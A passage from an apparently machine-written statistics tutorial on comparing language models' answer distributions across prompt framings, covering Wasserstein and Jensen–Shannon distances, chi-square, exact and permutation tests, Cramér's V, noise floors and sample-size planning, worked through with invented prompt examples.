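The cumulative share at a rating is the share of answers at that rating or below. On a scale from 1 to 7, with F_P(k) and F_Q(k) as the cumulative shares at rating k under the two conditions, the distance is:

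W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to 6

The sum stops at 6 because every answer is at 7 or below under both conditions. The result is in scale points per answer.

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are 4 and 40 percent are 5. One framing moves 30 percent of all answers from 4 to 5, and another moves the same 30 percent from 4 to 7.

| Share of answers at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
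|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the move from 4 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the move from 4 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

The move to 5 leaves a single gap of 0.30, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.30 points. The move to 7 leaves a gap of 0.30 at each of 4, 5 and 6, so the distance is 0.90 points. Total variation distance is 0.30 in both cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.19 bits, but only because the model never answered 7 before. Moving the same answers from 4 to 6, or from 4 to 1, would also give 0.19 bits.

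The formula works because each gap is the minimum share of answers that must cross the boundary between two adjacent ratings. If 60 percent of answers are 4 or below in one condition and only 30 percent are in the other, at least 30 percent of answers must cross from 4 to 5, and each crossing is one point of movement. De Angelis and Gray (2021) prove in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* that matching the answers in order of size achieves this minimum. With equal numbers of answers, a researcher can therefore sort both lists, pair them in order, and average the differences within pairs. In the original condition, ten answers consist of six 4s and four 5s. After the move to 7, they consist of three 4s, four 5s and three 7s. Three pairs differ by one point and three by two, so the average is nine points over ten pairs, or 0.90.

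As Williams and colleagues point out, total variation distance is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the total variation distance gives the average number of points moved by the answers that had to change, which is 1 for the move to 5 and 3 for the move to 7. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* gives bounds that put the Wasserstein distance between 0.30 and 1.80 points when the total variation distance is 0.30 on a seven-point scale.

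The model whose wellbeing rating went from 70 to 71 out of 100 had the maximum total variation distance but a Wasserstein distance of only one point.

### Dividing by the length of the scale

A one-point shift covers more of a five-point scale than of a ten-point one, so most studies divide the distance by its largest possible value, the highest rating minus the lowest. On a seven-point scale that value is 6, and the two moves above become 0.05 and 0.15.

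*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such distances from surveys, comparing how people in the same country answered the same question in two different years. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 percent in 1996 to 38.9 percent in 2018, while "very good" and "fairly good" together rose from 6.8 to 39.0 percent. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, but the divided distance is about 0.25. Only 390 of the 10,360 pairs of years in the study reached 0.20, the threshold for a "very strong" shift. A distance of 0.03 or less counted as stable.

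Those labels came from national surveys with at least 500 respondents per question, so a study with 25 answers per condition can't use them. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that even two halves of the same human ratings differed by 0.05 on one questionnaire and 0.03 on another.

Dividing also hides the scale's length. A distance of 0.25 is one point on a five-point scale and 2.25 points on a ten-point scale, so a paper that reports only the divided distance should also give the number of options.

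### When the distance is just the change in the average

In the seven-point example, the average rating rises from 4.4 to 4.7 after the move to 5 and to 5.3 after the move to 7. These changes of 0.30 and 0.90 equal the Wasserstein distances. The change in the average matches the distance whenever one condition's cumulative share is never below the other's. De Angelis and Gray prove this for the case where one set of ratings is higher throughout. If the gaps between the cumulative shares are positive at some ratings and negative at others, they partly cancel in the difference in averages but not in the distance. The distance is therefore never smaller than the difference in averages, as *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes.

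If a model always answers 4 under one condition and splits its answers equally between 3 and 5 under another, its average stays at 4, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 point because every answer moved by one point. If the answers split equally between 1 and 7 instead, the average is still 4 and the distance is 3 points.

A language model's average rating can hide extreme ratings that cancel out. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked models to rate statements such as "The boy is bad at math" after a short story that gave no evidence either way. Gemma 12B's ratings averaged −0.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, or almost no gender bias. Yet 24.4 percent of the ratings expressed strong agreement with the stereotype, and equally extreme ratings in the opposite direction cancelled them out. If a framing turned a model's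 moderate ratings into this pattern, the average would hardly change, but the Wasserstein distance would be large.

Many framings probably push ratings mostly one way, and then the Wasserstein distance adds little to the change in the average and leaves out its direction. Both are worth reporting, because half the difference between the distance and the size of the change in the average is the amount of movement against the main direction. For the model that split its answers between 3 and 5, this is half a point per answer, since half of the answers moved down by one point.

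### Whether every step is the same length

The formula gives every gap between adjacent ratings equal weight, so a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as a move from "neither" to "agree", even though the two may not be equal.

Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. Zhao and colleagues defend this by saying that answer codes "can arguably be considered interval data", which means that a one-point difference represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. Their example, a scale on which 1 means "agree" and 5 means "disagree", supports the order of the options but doesn't show that the steps between them are equal.

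Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that numbered options are not necessarily equally far apart, and that for some questions even their order is doubtful. One poll question asked whether a woman who wants to reach a top position in business is better off having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, or having none. In the dataset compiled by Santurkar and colleagues, these options are numbered 1, 2 and 3, so a switch from "early" to "none" counts as twice as large as a switch from "early" to "wait". Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40 percent of the answer sets in this dataset have a clear order.

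They also write that Wasserstein distance requires a meaningful order but not necessarily equal steps, which is true of the general definition. But numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 makes the steps equal in the calculation.

Middle options show how much judgement goes into spacing the answers on a numerical scale. When a question offers "Men are better", "Women are better" and "No difference", Santurkar and colleagues sensibly place "No difference" at 1.5, halfway between the other two.

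An alternative is to use only the order of the ratings. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* describes the Kolmogorov metric, the largest gap between cumulative shares, which stays the same however the ratings are spaced. But it is 0.30 for both the move from 4 to 5 and the one from 4 to 7, so it loses the distinction that led researchers to Wasserstein distance. Rank tests also need only the order, but they test for a change instead of measuring how far answers moved.

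### Averaging it with Jensen–Shannon distance

Merzlyakova and colleagues address the problem by combining two measures. Their composite is the average of the Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, and the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence), which ignores order. They used it to compare three models' answers to 158 gender-related poll questions with those of American respondents. The table gives the distances for the models' free-text answers, which another model sorted into the poll's options.

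| Model | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.249 | 0.508 | 0.379 |
| Llama 8B | 0.272 | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.271 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

Mistral is closer to the respondents than Llama is by Wasserstein distance, but Llama is closer by Jensen–Shannon distance. Both differences are fairly clear, because the 95 percent intervals for the two models don't overlap on either measure. The intervals do overlap on the composite, where the models look about equally close, so reporting only the composite would hide that the ranking depends on the measure.

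The equal weights don't give the measures equal influence either. Jensen–Shannon distance supplies about two thirds of the composite for free-text answers because its values are larger, partly because it takes a square root. In the seven-point example, it rises from 0.26 for the move to 5 to 0.43 for the move to 7, while the divided Wasserstein distance triples from 0.05 to 0.15. The composite less than doubles, from 0.15 to 0.29. The composite also has no unit, so it can't be read as a distance in scale points or an amount of information.

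Merzlyakova and colleagues leave "Refused" out of the Wasserstein half and include it in the Jensen–Shannon half, so a disagreement between the halves could come from refusals rather than from the order of the options.

The main problem with averaging is that half of the composite still depends on the assumed spacing between answers. If the answers have no real order, that half measures movement along an invented scale. Merzlyakova and colleagues introduced the composite to examine how sensitive their results are to these assumptions, but the two separate figures they also report do this better. Grief-Albert and colleagues also kept their two measures separate. Another solution is to choose the measure by the type of question, as Williams and colleagues did. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) does this too, using Wasserstein distance for attributes with a natural order, such as age and income.

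### Recalculating with other spacings

One defense of Wasserstein distance is that researchers don't need to know the true spacing, because they can try several and see whether the conclusion changes. For each spacing, the distance is the sum of the cumulative gaps, each multiplied by the length of its step. Dividing by the total length of the scale gives an average of the gaps weighted by step length, so the result always lies between the smallest gap and the largest.

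For some shifts, the spacing between points on the scale hardly affects the distance. Prompts C and D are an example, with denial, hedge and assertion as three points in that order and the one "other" reply to D left out. Denials make up 24 percent of the replies to C and 92 percent of the remaining replies to D, a gap of 0.68. Denials and hedges together make up 24 and 100 percent, a gap of 0.76. With equal steps, the distance is the sum of these gaps, 1.44 out of a possible 2, or 0.72 after division. Wherever a hedge is placed between a denial and an assertion, the divided distance stays between 0.68 and 0.76. This range is narrow because most of the replies have to move across the whole scale.

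The divided distance is much less stable for smaller moves. If each step on the seven-point scale could be anything from half to twice the standard length, the distance could be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.13 for the move from 4 to 5, and from 0.06 to 0.24 for the move from 4 to 7. A single figure such as 0.05 suggests more precision than the scale supports.

Two shifts can keep the same order under every spacing of the ratings, even though their sizes depend on the spacing. The move to 7 is always at least as large as the move to 5, because its cumulative gap is at least as large at every rating. If neither shift has a gap at least as large as the other's at every rating, some spacing will reverse their order. Suppose one framing moves 30 percent of answers from 4 to 5, and another moves 20 percent from 5 to 6. With equal steps, the distances are 0.30 and 0.20. But if the step from 5 to 6 is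 more than one and a half times as long as the step from 4 to 5, the second framing has the larger effect. Reporting this break-even ratio is more informative than reporting results for three or four arbitrary spacings, because readers can judge whether such a difference between steps is plausible.

Comparing average ratings instead of using Wasserstein distance doesn't avoid this problem, because the average also depends on the spacing between ratings. When a model's answers shift from all 4s to an even split between 3 and 5, the average stays the same only if the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. If the lower step is longer, the average falls.

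So the reply works well for comparisons and for shifts across most of the scale, but poorly for the exact size of a small shift. It can't help when the order itself is wrong, as with the question about having children, because every spacing keeps the same order. Researchers also need to choose the range of spacings before they see the answers, as they do with a coding scheme.

### Refusals need their own share

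A refusal has no position on the rating scale. The data files of the World Values Survey store "Don't know" as −1 and "No answer" as −2. If someone left these codes in, a change from 7 to "No answer" would count as nine points and a change from 1 to "No answer" as three. Placing refusals at the midpoint, 4, is no better, because a model that switched from answering 4 to refusing would show no change.

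Zhao and colleagues treat such codes as missing data and remove them, Saha and colleagues remove "don't know", and Williams and colleagues treat replies that match no option as non-responses. Czolgowski and Iyasele avoided the problem by leaving out survey questions about homosexuality and abortion, which they thought were more likely to trigger refusals. Their question about God produced no refusals in 31,500 queries.

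Dropping refusals can hide a shift in ratings, just as it can with assertions and denials. It can also make one appear if the model refuses selectively. If every 5 in the original condition of the seven-point example became a refusal, only 4s would remain, and the distance would be 0.40 points even though no answer moved from one rating to another.

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare refusal rates separately. For self-reports, this means reporting both the change in refusal rate and the Wasserstein distance between the remaining ratings for each pair of conditions. Combining them into one figure would require deciding how many scale points a refusal should count as. When refusals are common, the distance describes only the occasions when the model gave a rating, and those may be a very different selection in each condition.

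## Chi-square, exact and permutation tests of whether anything changed

Because of sampling noise, all three distances are usually above zero even between two batches of replies to the same prompt. If the model's true shares under prompt A were 92 percent denials and 8 percent assertions, two batches of 25 replies to A would have the same counts only about 21 percent of the time.

The size of a distance can't by itself show that anything changed. A significance test estimates how often sampling alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

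### Observed and expected counts

The chi-square test starts by assuming the null hypothesis, that both conditions have the same answer distribution. Prompts A and B together produced 11 assertions, 38 denials and one "other". Each prompt received 25 replies, so under the null hypothesis the expected count for each prompt is half of each total. When the batches are unequal, the expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total (Howell, *Chi-Square Test*). The table gives expected counts in brackets.

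| Prompt | Assert | Deny | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (5.5) | 23 (19) | 0 (0.5) | 25 |
| B | 9 (5.5) | 15 (19) | 1 (0.5) | 25 |

The statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Assertions contribute 4.45, denials 1.68 and the single "other" reply 1.00, for a total of 7.14.

Whether 7.14 is large depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary once the totals are fixed. Here, the totals and the numbers of assertions and denials under A determine the other four counts, so there are two degrees of freedom. In general, a table has (rows − 1) × (columns − 1) degrees of freedom. Hedges don't count as a column because neither prompt produced any.

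The p-value is the probability of a chi-square at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. For 7.14 on 2 degrees of freedom, it is about 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The calculation assumes that the prompt made no difference, so 0.03 is not the probability that this assumption is true.

Comparing A with C gives a chi-square of 23.7 on 1 degree of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in a million times. Comparing A with D gives 5.02 on 3 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.17. The p-value would be 0.025 on 1 degree of freedom, but it is higher on 3 because each extra category adds another way for differences to arise by chance.

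### Stock answers and small expected counts

These p-values come from the chi-square distribution, a smooth curve that only approximates how the statistic behaves with real counts. The approximation gets worse as expected counts fall. In Howell's extreme example, a two-by-two table whose row and column totals are all four, the statistic can only be 0, 2 or 8.

The usual safeguard is William Cochran's rule. For tables with more than one degree of freedom, at least 80 percent of the expected counts should be 5 or more, and none should be below 1 (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018, *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*). The comparison of A with B fails because two of its six expected counts are 0.5, and the comparison of A with D fails because six of its eight are below 5. Comparisons of self-reports will often fail, since a model that repeats a stock denial leaves very few replies in the other categories.

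Kroonenberg and Verbeek use an invented medical example to show how the chi-square test can mislead. Twelve patients had one of two operations or none. The chi-square test of whether survival depended on treatment gives a p-value of 0.0498, just low enough to count as significant, but an exact calculation gives 0.12, which is not.

That calculation is Fisher's exact test. It keeps the row and column totals fixed, lists every table that has those totals, and computes each one's probability under the null hypothesis. In the version Kroonenberg and Verbeek describe, the p-value is the total probability of all tables whose chi-square is at least as large as the observed one. Only 24 tables have the same totals as the one for A and B. When there are too many tables to list, software draws a large random sample of them. *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics*, a survey of community pharmacies, used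 200,000 random tables whenever a larger table broke Cochran's rule.

| Comparison | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Expected counts below 5 | Chi-square p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.14 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| A and C | 23.7 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| A and D | 5.02 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The approximate p-value is too high when comparing A with B and too low when comparing A with D, so a researcher can't correct it by assuming that it always errs in one direction. Here, the error happens not to change which results are significant at the 0.05 level.

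An exact test on a small table often rejects a true null hypothesis less than 5 percent of the time because so few outcomes are possible. This also makes real changes harder to detect. If the "other" reply to B counts as a denial, every expected count is above 5, and the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.017 while Fisher's test gives 0.037. Howell cites Campbell's large simulation study of two-by-two tables, which found that a slightly adjusted chi-square test keeps false positives close to the intended rate as long as no expected count is below 1. Below that, Fisher's test did best. Either test is defensible for the merged table if the researcher chooses it before seeing the p-values.

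### Reshuffling the condition labels

A permutation test reaches its p-value by a more direct route. If the prompt made no difference, the labels "A" and "B" on the replies are arbitrary, and any other way of assigning them was equally likely. For coded replies, the procedure is:

1. Calculate a distance between the two batches, such as the 0.32 between A and B.
2. Put all 50 replies into one pool.
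3. Pick 25 at random, label them A, and label the rest B.
4. Calculate the distance between these two artificial batches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times, and count how many of the artificial distances are at least 0.32.

About 180 of 10,000 reshuffles would reach 0.32, which gives a p-value of 0.018. Probably none would reach the 0.68 between A and C.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, adapt this procedure to uncategorized free text. They sample the same number of replies to an original and a changed prompt, and use a second model to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measure how similar the replies are within the original batch and across the two batches. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarity scores.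 In one experiment, they put "Act as a doctor" or another role before a medical question. GPT-4's answers shifted significantly for a comedian and a conference reviewer but not for any of the four medical roles.

They reshuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores because the scores are correlated. With 25 replies per prompt, there are 300 scores within the original batch and 625 across batches, and one odd reply to the original prompt affects 49 of them. Shuffling the scores would treat these as 49 separate pieces of evidence. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), assumed that the scores were interchangeable, but the 2025 version drops this assumption.

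The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of reshuffles and b is the number that match or exceed the observed distance. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the simpler b/m is wrong because it can be exactly zero, even though the observed arrangement is itself one of the possible arrangements. If none of 10,000 reshuffles reaches the distance between A and C, the p-value is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

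### Choosing what to calculate and what to shuffle

Any of the distances can serve as the statistic in a permutation test. For A and B, total variation distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and chi-square all give a p-value of 0.018, because the same reshuffles equal or exceed the observed value on each. For A and D, the p-value is 0.24 with Jensen–Shannon divergence or chi-square but 0.48 with total variation distance. D differs from A mainly in its rare answers, which Jensen–Shannon divergence and chi-square weight heavily. Reshuffles can also produce a total variation distance of 0.12 by splitting the denials unevenly, so nearly half of them reach it.

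When Rauba and colleagues repeated their role experiment with six distances, the set of roles flagged as significant depended on the distance, although their paper describes the significance decisions as consistent. Three versions of energy distance, which compares the gaps between batches with the gaps inside them, flagged all eight roles, including the four medical ones. Euclidean and Wasserstein distance flagged only the comedian, the reviewer and the child, and Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged only the reviewer and the child. A researcher could therefore report either that acting as a doctor changes the model's answers or that it doesn't, so researchers need to choose the distance in advance.

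Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) use total variation distance as the test statistic in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave three models puzzles with several correct solutions, collected 100 separate answers to each version, and compared which solutions the models chose. Mirroring or rotating the board significantly changed the distribution of chosen solutions in 28 of 30 comparisons for each model.

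Researchers can also use permutation tests for questions other than whether two conditions differ, depending on what they shuffle. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences depended on particular features of the items they compared. The experimenters shuffled the list of items 25,000 times, treated each order as a hidden preference ranking, and recorded how often items with each feature would have won. If the real win rate is far outside the range of these simulated rates, a ranking unrelated to the feature is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't show whether the preferences would hold under a new framing. Testing that would require shuffling the framing labels.

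### Rank and trend tests for ratings

Chi-square ignores the order of ratings, so it can miss a steady drift. Suppose a model rates its wellbeing on a 1-to-5 scale 25 times under each of two framings.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framing | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second framing | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The chi-square statistic is 6.4 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.17). The Mann–Whitney test, the standard rank test for two separate samples, compares every rating under the first framing with every rating under the second. The second is higher in 378 of the 625 pairs, lower in 138, and equal in the rest (p = 0.018). The chi-square test responds to any difference among the five shares, while the rank test detects only a tendency for ratings to go up or down.

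A rank test can miss a change that doesn't move ratings up or down overall. If all the ratings under one framing are 4 and those under the other are split evenly between 3 and 5, ratings under the second framing are higher than those under the first as often as they are lower, so the test gives no sign of a difference. A permutation test based on Wasserstein distance would detect this change, but it requires assuming how far apart the ratings are.

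Trend tests extend these tests to conditions with a natural order, such as the groups of one, two, five and ten invented participants in the conformity experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou. The pharmacy survey used Kendall's tau-b, which compares the number of pairs of observations in which two variables rise together with the number in which they move in opposite directions. A steady rise across the four group sizes is stronger evidence of social pressure than differences without a trend.

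### Correcting for many questions

A threshold of 0.05 allows, on average, one false positive in every twenty tests where nothing changed. If a questionnaire has 20 unrelated questions, each tested separately, the chance of at least one false positive when nothing changed is 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the three comparisons with A, the threshold becomes 0.0167, which the exact p-value for A and B, 0.018, just misses. Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects more often, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and stops at the first result above 0.05. With Holm's method, the difference between A and C is easily significant, the difference between A and B is significant with an adjusted p-value of 0.036, and the difference between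 A and D is not significant.

Another option, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. It suits a survey of many questions in which a few false leads are acceptable. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical self-reports, uses it and lists which tests are corrected together as a family. One family covers the rating changes for all 32 combinations of model and concept. Without such a list, a researcher could make the correction milder by dividing the tests into smaller families.

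*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reduces the number of tests by testing in stages. It first uses a chi-square test to check whether an outcome depends on the experimental condition at all, and compares individual conditions only if that result is still significant after correction.

Corrections also determine how many reshuffles a permutation test needs. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 reshuffles and applied Holm's method to 320 comparisons. Their smallest possible p-value was therefore about 0.0001, or 0.032 after multiplying by 320. With 5,000 reshuffles it would have been 0.064, and no comparison could have passed, however large the shift. Using b/m as the p-value would instead create false positives that no correction can remove, because b/m can be zero, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Phipson and Smyth describe tests on 30,000 genes with 1,000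 reshuffles each, where about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect.

### Answers from the same conversation

All these tests assume that the replies are independent, and repeating a question within one conversation breaks that assumption. Suppose we had asked the question twice in each conversation for A and B, and the model had repeated its first answer every time. All the counts would double, the chi-square would rise from 7.14 to 14.28, and the p-value would fall from 0.028 to 0.0008, although the second answers added no information.

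*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) studies whether the language of a question affects which country's institutions a chatbot assumes. Its pooled chi-square test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶⁸. Because the test assumes independent responses, the paper treats this result as descriptive only and bases its main claims on checks that account for the grouping of the data.

A permutation test can handle correlated observations by shuffling them in whole groups. *DXSP*, a study of gestures during persuasion, took three moments from each of 46 pairs of people. It shuffled the outcome labels between pairs, keeping each pair's three moments together, and recalculated chi-square each time. For self-reports, the equivalent is to keep all the answers from one conversation together. With five conversations per condition, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, and swapping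 the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/252, or about 0.008, no matter how many questions each conversation included.

### Size, sample count and Cramér's V

As critics of significance tests point out, a p-value mixes the size of a shift with the number of answers. If A and D had each received 100 replies with the same shares as before, the chi-square would have been four times as large, and the p-value would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.0002. With 100,000 replies per condition, even a change from 50 to 51 percent assertions would be highly significant. Almost any edit to a prompt probably changes the answer probabilities a little, so a researcher who collects enough replies can reject the null hypothesis for nearly any pair of prompts, including trivial rewordings. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) addresses this problem.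 A high p-value is just as ambiguous, because it may only mean that the sample was too small.

The usual reply is to report Cramér's V, which removes the sample size from chi-square:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

N is the total number of answers, and k is the number of conditions or of answer categories, whichever is smaller. With two conditions, V is the square root of χ²/N. V ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.38 for A and B, 0.69 for A and C, and 0.32 for A and D. Quadrupling the counts for A and D leaves V at 0.32.

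*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compares how three models reply to stories about vulnerable people, with 100 coded replies per model to each story. On one story, the difference between GPT's and Grok's replies had a V of 0.35 and a p-value of 0.0000006. The V for prompts A and B is slightly larger, but the exact p-value is much higher, at 0.018, because each prompt has only 25 replies.

V deals with the objection about size, but it can't replace the test because, like the other distances, it can be above zero by chance. When A and D are reshuffled, 24 percent of the shuffles produce a V of 0.32 or more, a value that counts as a medium effect under the thresholds in *DXSP*. *Machine learning-driven identification of virulence determinants in Borrelia burgdorferi* counts any V above 0.25 as strong. *A Quantitative Confirmation of the Currier Language Distinction* (2026), a study of the Voynich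 manuscript, compares V with shuffled data instead of fixed thresholds. For one pair of characters, V was 0.056, higher than in any of the 1,000 shuffles, while for another pair it was 0.047, well within the range of chance.

Like chi-square, V gives extra weight to rare answers. An answer that appears under only one of two equally sampled conditions adds the same amount to V² as to Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. For A and D, both totals are 0.100. V, like the divergence, therefore puts D almost as far from A as B is. Total variation distance is better to report alongside the p-value for readers who want to know how many answers changed.

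V also doesn't show which answers changed or in which direction. Standardized residuals, which Kroonenberg and Verbeek use in their surgery example, provide some of this information. Each residual is the difference between an observed and an expected count, divided by the typical size of that difference under the null hypothesis. Residuals above about 2 or below about −2 stand out. In the comparison of A with B, the residuals for A are −2.4 for assertions, +2.6 for denials and −1.0 for "other". The evidence of a change therefore comes from the assertions and denials, and the one unclassifiable reply could easily be due to chance.

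## How many answers it takes to see a shift

The noise floor is the average distance between two batches of replies to the same prompt. It is above zero because distances ignore whether each change is a rise or a fall. With signs kept, the change in the share of denials would average zero over many repeats, because chance rises and falls would cancel out.

The floor depends on the number of answers, the number of options and how evenly the model spreads its answers over them. A test can reliably detect a true shift only if the shift is well above the floor, so reliable detection often takes far more than 25 answers per condition.

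### The floor of each measure

Suppose an option has a true probability p and a researcher collects n answers under each condition. The option's share in one batch typically misses p by √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard deviation. For the difference between two batches, the standard deviation is √(2p(1 − p)/n). If the errors follow a normal curve, their average size without the sign is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. That gives 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)) for each option. Total variation distance halves the sum over options, so its floor is:

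TV floor ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

With five equally likely options, √(p(1 − p)) is 0.4 for each option, and the five values add up to 2. For 25 answers per condition, the noise floor is therefore 2/√(25π), or about 0.23. For 100 answers per condition, it is about 0.11, because four times as many answers halve the noise.

For Jensen–Shannon divergence, the formula comes from banking, where analysts monitor whether the default risks that a model predicts have drifted. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that when two samples come from the same distribution, the divergence in nats is roughly one eighth of the sum of (difference in shares)²/p. That sum behaves like a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of options, multiplied by 1/m + 1/n for samples of m and n answers. With n answers in each,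 4n times the divergence therefore follows a chi-square distribution. The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so:

JSD floor ≈ (k − 1) / (4n) nats

With five options, the formula predicts an average divergence of 0.040 nats (0.058 bits) at 25 answers per condition and 0.010 nats (0.014 bits) at 100. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the result on 10,000 pairs of simulated samples with ten options and found an average of 0.0023 nats. They report a sample size of 500, for which the formula predicts 0.0045 nats, but all their reported averages match its predictions for 1,000. Earlier, Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues approximated the mean, variance and distribution of the divergence for random sequences (*Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, 2002).

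As answers accumulate, the floor for Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks faster than the floor for total variation. This doesn't make small shifts easier to detect, because the divergence a small shift produces is proportional to the square of the shift, so it shrinks faster too. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, has a floor of about 0.23 in base 2 for five options and 25 answers, and halving that floor takes four times as many answers.

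Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between cumulative shares. Each gap behaves like the gap on a two-option question, "this rating or below" against "above it". With F as the cumulative share at each step of the scale:

Wasserstein floor ≈ Σ 2√(F(1 − F) / (πn))

*Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces* (Sommerfeld and Munk, 2016) gives the limit theorem behind this formula, which covers any finite list of options with any distances between them. In the paper's simulations, the approximation was already good for small samples. On a seven-point scale with evenly spread ratings, the floor is about 0.59 points at 25 answers and 0.29 at 100. It is much lower if the model uses only part of the scale. When 60 percent of answers are 4 and 40 percent are 5, only the step between 4 and 5 has any noise, and the floor at 25 answers is 0.11 points. With 25 answers, a distance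 of 0.30 points is therefore nearly three times the floor for that model but about half the floor for one that uses the whole scale evenly.

### Prompts A to D against their floors

The formulas need the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the usual substitute is each answer's share of the two batches combined, as in a chi-square test. For A and B, these shares give a total variation floor of 0.111. The table also gives the average distance over all possible reshuffles of the prompt labels, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

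| Comparison | Total variation distance | Floor by formula | Floor by reshuffling | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Floor by formula | Floor by reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.32 | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| A and C | 0.68 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.383 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| A and D | 0.12 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.061 |

The distance between A and B is nearly three times its floor. The distance between A and D is 0.12, barely above its floor, so most of it could be noise.

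Equal distances can have very different floors. The wellbeing ratings used above to compare the chi-square and rank tests had the same total variation distance as A and B, 0.32. But those ratings were spread over five options, so their floor is 0.23, and the distance is only about 1.4 times the floor. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.96 points against a floor of 0.40, or 2.4 times the floor. This margin is clearer because the ratings shifted in one direction.

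The formulas are least reliable for rare answers, whose counts are too small to follow a normal curve. In the comparison of A and D, the divergence formula gives 0.043 bits and reshuffling gives 0.061. A single "other" reply must fall entirely in one of the two batches, so it adds 0.02 bits to every reshuffle. Over fresh samples, an answer that turns up about once per batch adds roughly 15 percent more to the floor than the formula gives, while one that turns up once in ten batches adds only a quarter of the formula's amount.

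Karasan and Hekimoğlu set a stricter requirement for the approximation than Cochran's rule does, requiring an expected count of at least 5 for every option in each sample, or 10 if the distribution is skewed. If the counts are lower, they recommend merging options or using a permutation test. With 25 answers per condition, the looser threshold allows at most five options, and only if the model uses them equally often. Prompts that mostly produce a stock denial give a skewed distribution, so the reshuffled floor is safer for them.

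### The smallest shift a study can reliably detect

The floor is an average, so chance often produces a larger divergence. For a test at the 5 percent level, the chi-square approximation gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence threshold of 0.086 bits for A and B and 0.113 bits for A and D, around three times the floor. Only A and B exceed their threshold, with a divergence of 0.114 bits, compared with 0.100 bits for A and D.

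Even a true shift as large as the threshold would fail the test about half the time, because sampling noise can also make a shift look smaller. Researchers therefore plan for a given power, the probability that the test detects a true shift of a stated size. The convention is 80 percent. For a change in one answer's share from p₁ to p₂, with p̄ as their average, the number of answers needed per condition is about:

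n ≈ (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

| Starting share | Rise of 5 points | Rise of 10 points | Rise of 20 points | Rise of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1,570 | 390 | 93 | 39 |
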